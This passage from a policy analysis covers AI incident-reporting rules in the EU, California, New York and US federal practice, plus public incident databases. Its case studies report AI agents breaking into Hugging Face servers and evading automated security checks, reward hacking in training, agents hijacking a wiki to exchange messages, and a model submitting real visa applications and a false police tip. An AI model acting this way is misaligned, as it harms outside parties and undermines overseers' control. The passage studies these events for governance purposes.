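Under Article 73, the provider has to report to the national authority once it has established that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. The report is due no later than two days after awareness of the incident for critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other cases. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. The deadline can run from when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a deployer that takes a week to tell the provider leaves it less time to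 report.

The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. This is sensible because changing the software while looking for a fault may leave an outside investigator with nothing to examine.

These rules have little practical effect yet. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that in June 2026 the EU postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for the Act's own list of sensitive uses and the later one for AI in regulated products. The article on incident reports is in a different chapter from most of the postponed duties, but it covers only high-risk systems, and companies do not yet have to treat their systems as high-risk.

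These rules would probably not cover the note-writing product in the blood thinner example, even in 2028. Writing medical notes is not on the list of sensitive uses. Software in the lowest class of medical device does not usually count as high-risk either, because its maker needs no outside approval. For device software that does count as high-risk, most incidents fall under the existing device rules, and the Act adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights.

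### From the product maker to the model developer

Even where the high-risk rules apply, the Act does not explicitly require a product maker to pass a finding to the developer of the model it built on. Articles 25 and 53 cover information going the other way, from the developer to the product maker. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the two on the information, technical access and help that the developer gives the product maker. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to give product makers documentation on what the model can and cannot do.

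A product maker may still tell the model's developer out of self-interest, because it has to correct the fault and probably can't fix it alone if it lies in the model's training. But it could also switch to a competitor's model or write a workaround. Either would satisfy its duty and leave the original model unchanged for every other customer.

Information can also reach the developer through a regulator. If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, Article 75 lets it ask the AI Office to obtain that information. The developer would at least learn that someone was investigating, though the authority decides whether to ask.

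Gardhouse and colleagues expect AI agents to make this problem worse by widening the gaps between what the model developer, the product maker and the deployer each know. The gap is widest for open-weight models, such as Whisper, because anyone can download and run them, and OpenAI cannot update those copies. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), which summarizes a memo the two wrote on New York's law, says that developers of open-weight models have trouble observing incidents at all. Matias and Zhang want reporting duties to extend along the whole supply chain. This would be the most direct solution to the hospital's problem, but neither California nor New York has adopted it.

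### Models with systemic risk

EU law already requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models on the market, to track and document serious incidents. They must report these incidents, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. These duties have applied since August 2025. The AI Office has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

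A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, defines "without undue delay" in days. After learning that their model was involved, signatories promise to send a first report within two days for critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms. They also promise updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports should cover the root cause, the outputs that contributed, what the company has done or plans to do, and any near misses that seem connected.

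Signatories also promise to look for incidents in police reports, the press, research and incident databases, and to tell product makers and users how to report incidents to them. These promises are the closest thing in the European rules to an official route for a hospital's finding to reach the model developer, but they don't require the product maker to pass the finding on to the developer.

The EU's definition of a serious incident includes indirect harm. If a person died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, and there was evidence that the model had contributed, the developer could have ten days to report the death. The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk or withdraw a model, and can fine it for refusing. By contrast, Meta's Oversight Board can only recommend changes to a classifier.

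### California's four triggers

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
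2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out this behaviour, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth can apply before anybody is harmed. The threshold for a catastrophic risk is also high. Roughly, the model would have to contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of a kind the law lists.

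A developer has 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The form includes a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model, so the law does not exempt a company's own use. Members of the public can file reports too. The state may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law makes no similar provision for other developers, who will have to rely on an anonymised annual summary that starts in 2027.

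New York's RAISE Act originally set its own threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Sidhu and colleagues found that the final version uses California's definition instead. New York's law and a similar one in Illinois will allow only 72 hours for a report when they take effect at the beginning of 2027 (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). The newer laws therefore require faster reports but cover few additional events.

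None of these state laws would require anyone to report the surgical patient's bleeding. The hospital and the product maker are not frontier developers, and a dropped word in a medical note does not fit any of the four triggers.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No customer was using the agents. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, doing much of this within 13 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

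Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face had worked out that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible, but not which model powered it. OpenAI identified the models as its own on 21 July, a date the AI Incident Database also gives. For those five days, Hugging Face had a detailed finding but did not know which developer to send it to.

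Usage restrictions on commercial AI models also blocked Hugging Face's forensic work, so the company turned to open-weight models. Martin wrote in The Record that it was unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack if Hugging Face had not.

OpenAI had received warnings much earlier. According to its 26 August account, an internal team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. The company wrote that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Meta's engineers had also received an alert about the Colombian cartoon while the wrong entry stayed in the bank. At both companies, the problem was detected, but the finding did not reach someone who would act on it.

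OpenAI's other main finding was that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools failed. One agent, for example, copied the answer to a task and earned the reward for completing it. Training meant to teach the agents to finish their work was therefore also teaching some of them to break the rules. CyberScoop reported that the company concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

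That finding is very useful to a model developer because it identifies what to change in the training. According to Martin, OpenAI's first announced repairs were instead to add unspecified infrastructure controls and to give Hugging Face access to its frontier models without the restrictive filters. By the time of the August report, OpenAI had also taken measures to stop agents from carrying out complex cyberattacks on their own. Tighter controls can contain an agent without removing the habit it has learned. To check the training, engineers could give a retrained model tasks with broken tools and count how often it stops and reports the problem.

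METR and Redwood Research published an independent assessment on the same day as OpenAI's report. But OpenAI had agreed to the assessment voluntarily. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, says that the investigations produced concrete lessons but that their limited scope left important questions unanswered.

### Whether OpenAI had to report

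OpenAI notified the EU about the breach, but it is unclear whether the law required this. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, gives two reasons why it may not have. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the reporting duty in Article 55 applies to developers whose models are already on the market. OpenAI says the main driver of the intrusion was an internal research model that it never released. The most demanding tests usually come before a release, so the exemption covers the period when a developer is most likely to discover that a model behaves dangerously.

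There are also arguments for a duty to report. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and another company's servers are a real-world setting. However, the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape does not fit that definition well. If a model that OpenAI already sold also took part, the reporting duty might apply to that model.

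The breach also arguably falls outside the definition of a serious incident, according to Fischer and Presta, because it did not kill or injure anyone or disrupt critical infrastructure. The Commission has said in guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidance is not binding.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office was nevertheless investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin writes that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed the requests but did not name the companies. She said the questions covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor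 the use of their models.

OpenAI has also filed an EU report about a dormant German wiki that its agents took over in the spring and used to exchange messages. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission would not say when it received the report, so the public cannot judge whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay. A Commission spokesperson said such reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company plans to take. If the AI Office enforces that standard, companies will have to report what they plan to change in the model or its surroundings, as well as what happened.

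According to GovAI, California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold.

| Trigger | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Stolen or altered weights, with death or injury | Nobody died or was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control, with death or injury | Arguably a loss of control, but without casualties |
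| Deception that shows increased catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

Only the fourth comes close to applying. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies. Officials would have had to decide whether evading an automated check amounts to deceiving the developer, and whether it showed a materially higher risk of a catastrophe. A cautious official could reasonably answer no to either question. If agents can take over part of another company's systems without meeting the threshold, California will learn very little from its reports until a much worse incident occurs.

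Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general later sent the company a subpoena. State prosecutors can use these powers to get evidence that a reporting law would not have produced, but they mainly want to establish who broke the law.

### Anthropic's visa applications

Anthropic's case did less harm and is easier to understand. The company was testing whether a model could fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, counts 20 incomplete visa applications. According to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, the model submitted one in May and 19 in August, and Anthropic told the State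 Department on 8 October. The department had not processed any of the applications and said its systems were never compromised.

The next day, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes several kinds of unwanted behaviour. Anthropic had briefed the White House about the cases involving government websites and notified each agency. It judged the real-world effects minimal and considered the behaviour much less severe than in the security incidents it had reported in July and September.

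Nobody was injured, and the model apparently did not deceive Anthropic, so none of California's four triggers applied. The EU's definition does not fit either. Anthropic's reports to the agencies were therefore voluntary under these laws.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a narrower change, in which the company switched off some live web functions and added oversight. Either change would protect the State Department from further test applications. But like Waymo's decision to keep its taxis off motorways, both limit where the system can go without changing how it behaves. Customers use Claude on the live web, and a model that looks for a workaround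 when a page fails to load in a test could also do so when working for them.

Anthropic had looked more closely at the model itself after the earlier security incidents. It found that Claude was reckless in pursuing a task and tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, which Anthropic called biased reasoning. Biased reasoning could also explain the visa applications, although Anthropic's finding was about other cases. Training could address it by rewarding a model for stopping when it cannot tell a practice site from a real one. Anthropic also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks.

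Detection was the slowest step in this group of cases. Another Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Hoefer reports that Anthropic noticed it in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained that finding and reporting it had taken about two months. A 15-day limit that starts on discovery would have made little difference, since most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew. A company that rarely reads its logs can meet such a deadline and still report an event months after it happened.

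In other cases, developers were slow to disclose incidents. Fischer and Presta report that after OpenAI discovered one of its agents had breached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked.

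### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, a think tank, argues that current laws do not ensure that companies report such incidents, that outsiders investigate them, or that the rest of the industry learns from them. The public found out about the recent cases through researchers, government evaluators and companies' own disclosures. The table lists GovAI's recommendations alongside the events of 2026.

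| Recommendation | How it bears on the 2026 cases |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI's warnings in May and June came before the breach |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Both main cases happened during testing |
| Require independent investigation of serious events and near misses | OpenAI and Anthropic chose to let outsiders in |
| Make it easier to attribute an agent's actions | Hugging Face did not know whose model it was dealing with |
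| Specify what data developers must keep | Fifteen states had to ask OpenAI to preserve documents |
| Test safe harbours, which give companies some legal protection for early, candid reports | A company's frank account can help those who sue it |
| Require plans to fix failures, follow them up and share the lessons | California does not require a report to include a plan for repairs |

The last one would help the later steps most. A prompt and honest report may lead to no change in the model if nobody asks afterwards what the developer did. Sharing the lessons matters too, because several developers had similar incidents within a few months. If OpenAI had told its competitors in May what its team had noticed, they could have looked for the same behaviour in their own tests.

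An independent investigation of every near miss would cost far too much, and GovAI recommends one only for sufficiently serious events. Those events are hard to define. California's definition, which sets the threshold by the number of casualties, illustrates the difficulty.

### The White House and the NIST practices

Soon after Anthropic's disclosure, on 9 October, Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) were the first to report, in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, that the US administration would require AI companies to report incidents. The demand came from the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force named after the administration's preferred term for AI. Companies would have to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, which the task force called a national security obligation. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that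 the visa applications prompted the demand, which was the task force's first action.

Aydogan notes that the statement named no penalties or means of enforcement. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may obey anyway, but one that prefers to stay quiet cannot easily tell what it risks. A few days later, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents.

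The day after that, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents: the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to Hoefer, the main definition is that of a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these undermine the limits, security measures or human oversight that its operator had set up. The definition includes incidents that affect only the developer, but excludes events that an attacker mainly caused, for instance by planting instructions for the agent.

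This definition fits the 2026 cases much better than California's does. The Hugging Face breach and the visa applications would probably qualify, as would the escape that OpenAI's team noticed in May, seven weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. The practices also define a control near miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

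The agencies ask developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agents did, and find the root cause. Developers should then write a report and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. That last practice would have given the staff on call in June a reason to stop the evaluation. The practices also set up channels for companies to report incidents and near misses to the three agencies. However, they concern training and evaluation, so they don't help the hospital or anyone else who finds a fault in a finished product.

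### Objections to wider reporting

The most practical objection is the volume of work. Developers run enormous numbers of tests, and agents constantly try things that fail. If every attempt to get around a restriction were a reportable near miss, engineers would spend their time writing more reports than officials could read, and officials might miss the important ones. Automation helps only partly. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

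The federal definition reduces the burden by covering only significant actions, and a developer could send minor events as a monthly count. A large developer could surely manage the remaining burden, but a small company selling note-writing software might not, which is a problem for extending reporting along the supply chain. Matias and Zhang suggest building shared infrastructure that makes reports easier to file.

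The need for secrecy is a stronger objection, at least to public reports. Anthropic left out the names of the organisations its models had affected, partly because they asked it to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It gave less detail about each case for the same reason. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to make companies publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. Other developers could learn a lot from such records, but criminals could too. A developer could instead give the government a full account and publish a shorter one. Its competitors would then see only the shorter account unless the government also had a confidential way to pass on the technical lessons.

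Lawyers worry more about liability because, as Hoefer observes, a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as an engineer. The criminal risk may be small in the United States. According to Fischer and Presta, the main federal computer crime law requires proof that someone intended the unauthorised access, which is hard to show when an agent acted by itself. But the risk of civil lawsuits and state investigations is still enough to make a company's lawyers edit a report before anyone else reads it.

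Matias and Zhang think New York's law already gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. A safe harbour is meant to weaken that incentive. Critics can fairly object that a company should not escape responsibility for a break-in by reporting it promptly. A narrower safe harbour would keep the company's analysis of causes out of court, much as federal law does with the NTSB's crash reports, but leave the logs available to the people the company harmed. It could also exclude companies that had ignored earlier warnings. Under that rule, OpenAI might have lost its protection because of the alert of 27 June, but it would have had good reason to report the escape in May.

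## Incident databases

Companies send most legally required incident reports to governments, which publish little of what they receive. In principle, a developer could use public incident databases to learn of a fault that no customer has reported to it. The best known are the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI incident monitor and the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository. All three rely mainly on news stories, which rarely contain the details an engineer needs to find the cause of a fault.

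### How incidents get into the databases

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | AIAAIC repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds incidents | The public and the database's editors | Software that searches the news | The public and volunteers |
| What qualifies | An alleged harm or near harm involving AI | Actual harm (incident) or plausible future harm (hazard) | A public "disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis", or a controversy |
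| What an entry contains | Developer, deployer, people harmed, source reports | AI-written summary, kind of harm, severity, people affected, place | Summary, causes and consequences, links to news coverage |

Anyone can submit a published report to the AI Incident Database through a web form, and an editor decides whether to accept it. The submitter needs only a plausible argument that harm occurred. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, counted 962 incidents and 4,743 linked reports in March 2025. Most contributors had submitted a single report, while a few had submitted hundreds, and the most active were current or former editors. One of these contributors told the researchers about stopping the search for articles on an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or when time ran out.

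Nearly all the reports come from English-language media. The collection depends on what journalists find newsworthy and what a few people have time to enter, so it shouldn't be used to estimate how often AI fails. Trends can also mislead. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 109 incidents that editors added between February and April 2026, but some of them had happened earlier.

The OECD's monitor is largely automatic. Software groups news articles about the same event and labels each group as an incident or a hazard, with an AI-generated explanation. It can cover far more news than a few editors could read, but some of its labels are doubtful. For example, it labelled a service outage an AI incident although the company denied that AI had caused it. The software's explanation was that an AI system had malfunctioned and was among the affected services. Some entries, such as one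 about Elon Musk's warnings that AI could lead to human extinction, don't describe a particular event.

According to *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025), volunteers around the world maintain AIAAIC, and its entries are more detailed than those of similar collections. That detail is not necessarily technical, though. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used 342 AIAAIC entries alongside thousands of security records. It found that the AIAAIC entries read like journalism and gave a weaker basis for counting types of failure.

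### The entry on Rebecca Green's medical record

Incident 1695 in the AI Incident Database closely resembles the blood thinner example. Rebecca Green, an Australian patient, agreed to let her urologist use an AI scribe, or note-writing software, at her first appointment. The scribe falsely wrote in her record that she used psychedelic mushrooms. The Australian broadcaster ABC published her story in August 2026, and the database added it about a month later.

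The entry is based on that one news report, and the AI Incident Database lists the deployer as "Doctors". The entry's title does not name the scribe, so an engineer at a company that makes speech models could not tell from it whether her company's model was involved. If she learned the product's name from the news report, she would still have to find out which model the product was using that day.

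The engineer would then need the recording, the transcript and the draft note to tell whether the speech model or the model that wrote the note had added the mushrooms. A news story is unlikely to show which one did, and the database's basic fields cover the event, the parties and the source reports, but not the model's version or inputs. So she knows that a scribe made a serious mistake, but doesn't have what she needs to write a regression test.

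Entries that draw on lawsuits can be more specific. Another entry in the AI Incident Database names GPT-4o as the model that allegedly discouraged a Florida pastor, Scott Winters, from seeking hospital treatment before he was admitted with a massive blood clot in his lungs. It links to the legal complaint, which is one side's account but could help an engineer find the conversation. However, Winters was admitted in July 2025, and the entry was created more than a year later.

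The database can record the same fault in forty hospitals without creating forty separate incidents. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) explains that editors can treat an event as a variant of an earlier incident if the two have similar causes, harms and system characteristics. This is a good idea, but editors need to know the cause. With only Green's story and a similar one from another clinic, they could match the harm but would have to guess whether the fault was the same.

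### What aviation has that the database lacks

Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, began work on it in late 2018. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) writes that he followed the example of industries such as aviation because they systematically collect failures and use them to improve safety. AI companies had no shared record of this kind and were repeating one another's mistakes.

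Aviation's record comes from investigators and aviation workers rather than the news. Specialists at agencies such as the NTSB investigate accidents and publish detailed findings. Pilots and other workers can also report their own mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which has received more than two million reports since 1975.

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim explain why people trust the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the system and removes identifying details from the reports. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The regulator also involved the industry early in the design.

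The AI Incident Database has no investigators who can demand a company's logs, and it cannot protect an engineer who describes a fault in her employer's model. Its reports mostly come from people outside the companies. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) points out that NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has a sampling problem too, and that NASA warns its reports cannot show how often something happens. But an ASRS report can be a first-hand account by the person who made the mistake, whereas a news story about a chatbot usually describes only what the chatbot did.

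McGregor concedes that companies and governments have not contributed their own incidents as he had hoped. He blames the fear of lawsuits, in which a court may order a company to hand over its incident records. Companies collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without the word "harm", but rarely share them.

### How companies respond to incidents

In 2023 the database's editors began tagging official responses from developers and deployers. They hoped these would explain what had happened, why, and how the company would prevent a recurrence. Richards and colleagues examined all 48 incidents with a tagged response, which together had 638 reports. Editors had tagged 163 of these reports as responses, but only five met the database's own definition of a public, official response from a responsible party. The others were mostly remarks to journalists or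 reactions from victims, campaigners and legislators.

None of the five official responses had enough technical detail for other developers to learn from, and no company appeared to have submitted a response itself. The five included a Microsoft executive's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had posted racist messages, and Google's statement about its Gemini chatbot, which had generated historical images of racially diverse Nazis.

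The database also includes Epic's sepsis model, as Incident 123. The response tagged in that entry is a spokesperson's remark that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. An engineer who read only that response would not learn about the unreliable labels or the antibiotic orders.

Companies that both built and deployed the system accounted for 45 per cent of all incidents but only 33 per cent of those with a response. Richards and colleagues found no response from the developer in incidents where another business, like the hospital, had deployed a large developer's language model. They also found tentative signs that organisations receive fuller responses than individual users do, so a hospital might get a fuller response than its patient would, but the evidence comes from very few cases.

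Companies may have acted on incidents that have no tagged response. Editors can tag only what someone submits, and a company may publish its account elsewhere or fix a model without announcing it. Waymo, in a recall report, and OpenAI, on its website, have published far more useful explanations than these five.

Xiao and colleagues looked for actions as well as statements. They read all 1,060 complete AIAAIC entries submitted before December 2024 and developed categories from a sample of 200. They then had GPT-4 Turbo sort the entries, using each entry's summary and linked articles. One incident could fall into several categories.

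| What followed the incident | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 541 | 51% |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% |
| Lawsuit | 176 | 17% |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 121 | 11% |
| Fine, prosecution, dismissal or other penalty | 114 | 11% |
| Change to the AI's design or development | 112 | 11% |
| Change to a law or policy | 79 | 7% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% |
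| Permanent or long-term withdrawal of a product or feature | 47 | 4% |

About one incident in nine led to a known change in the AI's design or development, and companies made nearly all of these changes voluntarily. LinkedIn, for example, added more diverse names to the data behind an algorithm that had shown gender bias. This count also includes new safeguards around a model, so the share of incidents that led to retraining must be smaller.

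These figures are rough. In a test against human coders, GPT-4 Turbo was right about the actions 87 per cent of the time, so the error could be sizeable in a category that covers only a tenth of the incidents. The true number of changes would be higher if companies made repairs without announcing them. But news coverage draws attention to incidents, and companies may be less likely to repair faults that nobody has written about. The study also didn't examine whether the changes worked.

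### AI incidents in company filings

American law requires listed companies to disclose, in public filings, matters important enough to affect investors' decisions. If these filings included AI incidents, investors might press a company to spend money on preventing more of them. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) tested how often AI incidents appear in the filings.

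One study started with the 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in a July 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database. It could match 307 of these to 21 companies listed in the United States, and Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for more than three quarters of the matches. For each matched incident, the study searched the annual, quarterly and current reports that the company filed with the securities regulator in the following 12 months.

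| Strongest disclosure in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language was often only loosely relevant. It covered both the kind of technology and the kind of harm involved in just 84 of the 278 cases. A company whose chatbot had invented a crime might warn investors about chatbots or about errors without mentioning that its chatbot had already made one.

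Money or legal trouble seems to explain most of the seven exceptions. Zillow disclosed about $304 million in charges for closing a business that had used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise. Tesla's filings mentioned a directly related legal matter for only one of its 36 incidents in the sample. No company's filings contained anything specific about the 57 incidents involving generative AI errors.

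The result is reliable for the filings themselves. The researchers read every relevant filing for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents and found nothing they had missed. A second look at the borderline cases would raise the number of specifically identified incidents from four to five, which makes little difference.

The study shows that neither investors nor anyone else can use these filings to find out what went wrong with a company's AI. The companies did not necessarily break the law, since many of the incidents were probably too small to matter to investors. The search also left out press releases, blogs and regulators' announcements, where companies do discuss repairs, and the study excluded 243 incidents involving private companies.

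### From a database entry to a test

No developer is publicly known to have changed a model's training or tests because of an entry in one of these databases. It may have happened privately, since the AI Incident Database was made partly for engineers and a company worried about lawsuits has little reason to announce such a change. It would also be hard to prove that a database entry led to a change, because most entries repeat news stories and the developer may well have read the original story. Nabla, for example, tested its speech model on the samples in the Whisper study within days of a news report.

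Developers could also use the databases before anything goes wrong, to see which risks they have overlooked. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao and colleagues collected the model cards on Hugging Face, short documents in which developers describe their models. They took 37,401 mentions of risks from 64,116 cards with a section on risk and reduced them to 2,863 distinct, categorised risks. They compared these with risks identified by researchers and with harms in the AI Incident Database. Developers wrote mostly about technical problems such as bias and paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, which are common in the database.

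*RiskRAG* (2025) found that about 86 per cent of some 450,000 model cards did not mention any risks, and that only 2,672 of the risk sections in the rest were unique, so most developers who included one had copied it. The paper presents a tool, also called RiskRAG, that shows developers relevant incidents and possible remedies while they write a model card. Developers who tried it said the material inspired them, but a better model card does not change the model unless someone acts on it.

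Researchers have also built tests from incident records. *RealHarm* (2025) collects real failures of products that use language models and cites many entries in the AI Incident Database, including one about ChatGPT's false claim that a mayor had been to prison for bribery. The Agent Incident Registry, a newer collection about AI agents, requires each relevant record to identify the mechanism of the failure. Researchers use its records as starting points for test scenarios, and the mechanisms help them notice what their existing tests leave out.

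*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) comes closest to turning a public report into a regression test. It introduces ROGUE-AI, a system that rebuilds a reported incident offline, along with a control that differs in the suspected cause. In one case, an agent had wiped a company's live data. The researchers built a coding project whose tests used the live database, and a matching project whose tests used a temporary one. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the sessions with the first project and in none of the 15 control sessions. This is good evidence, unavailable from the news story alone, that running tests on the live database helped cause the loss.

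Across all the incidents, ROGUE-AI reproduced the reported harm in 89 per cent of its replications. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek each still made the reported mistakes in 18 to 33 per cent of sessions, compared with at most 1 per cent of control sessions. In a reconstruction of the incident at Australia's Medicare portal, the models entered the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions. The developers' repairs had therefore not stopped the models from making these mistakes. The repairs may still have reduced the danger through controls outside the models, which a reconstruction might not include.

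This method suits agents because an engineer can rebuild a database or website from a written description. It would be less useful for Green's appointment because nobody can reconstruct the sound of a conversation from a newspaper article.

### Proposals for better reporting

Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes one proposal for a national database to which companies would report incidents. The Future Society, a non-profit, called for the database, and several other organisations have supported it. Researchers disagree about who should have to report and who should receive the reports.

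*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, by the Georgetown University think tank CSET, recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. A government authority would set minimum requirements, which other agencies and private organisations could adapt to their own fields. Reports would go to a body independent of the company involved. CSET found only two organisations actively collecting AI incident reports from citizens, so citizen reporting would fill a gap. Under such a scheme, the patient, the surgeon and the product maker might each report the same surgical bleed, and an investigator could compare their accounts.

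However, most citizens can describe the harm but not the cause. Many reports that "the AI got it wrong" would take a long time to read and might contain little an engineer could use. Letting each agency adapt the requirements could also scatter reports about the same model across separate systems, unless the minimum requirements include the model's name and version.

Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine industries, including nuclear power, medicine and rail, to work out which designs suit which purposes. They advise against using one system both to learn from incidents and to punish people for them, because people will not volunteer their mistakes to a body that may fine them. A government could instead run a confidential system for near misses alongside compulsory reports of serious harm. Compulsory reporting can work; in a study they cite, laws that made companies report data breaches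 to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10 per cent.

They also suggest that model developers and product makers each set up a channel for users' reports. A European survey of people who had problems with consumer products shows why both are necessary. Among them, 81 per cent had complained to the shop or service provider, 26 per cent to the manufacturer and 10 per cent to a public authority. If hospitals behave similarly, most findings will reach only the product maker unless it passes them on.

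Companies may ignore a voluntary system. When American rail regulators copied ASRS, only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Wei and Heim themselves doubt that the aviation model suits AI, because developers compete fiercely, keep technical details secret and have almost no labour unions to help run a reporting programme. A regulator that worked as closely with AI companies as the aviation regulator does with airlines might also start to put the AI companies' interests first.

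In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose an adverse event reporting system for AI like those for drugs and medical devices. The main developers would have to report severe events on a short list, which regulators would revise as they learned more. Product makers and users could report other events voluntarily, with some legal protection. Reports would go through existing channels where possible, so a report of a medical device failure would go to the FDA and one of an aircraft failure to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, with cross-references between agencies.

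Starting with a short list addresses the worry that reports will overwhelm officials, and using existing channels costs less than creating a new agency. But the list would probably leave out the kind of near miss that people can learn from with the least harm, and the authors acknowledge that voluntary systems suffer from under-reporting. Medicine's experience is discouraging. By one estimate that Wei and Heim cite, manufacturers file 90 per cent of the reports in the FDA's central database, and they do so because the law requires it. Existing channels also have gaps. For example, a note-writing product that isn't a medical device has no obvious place in the FDA's system.

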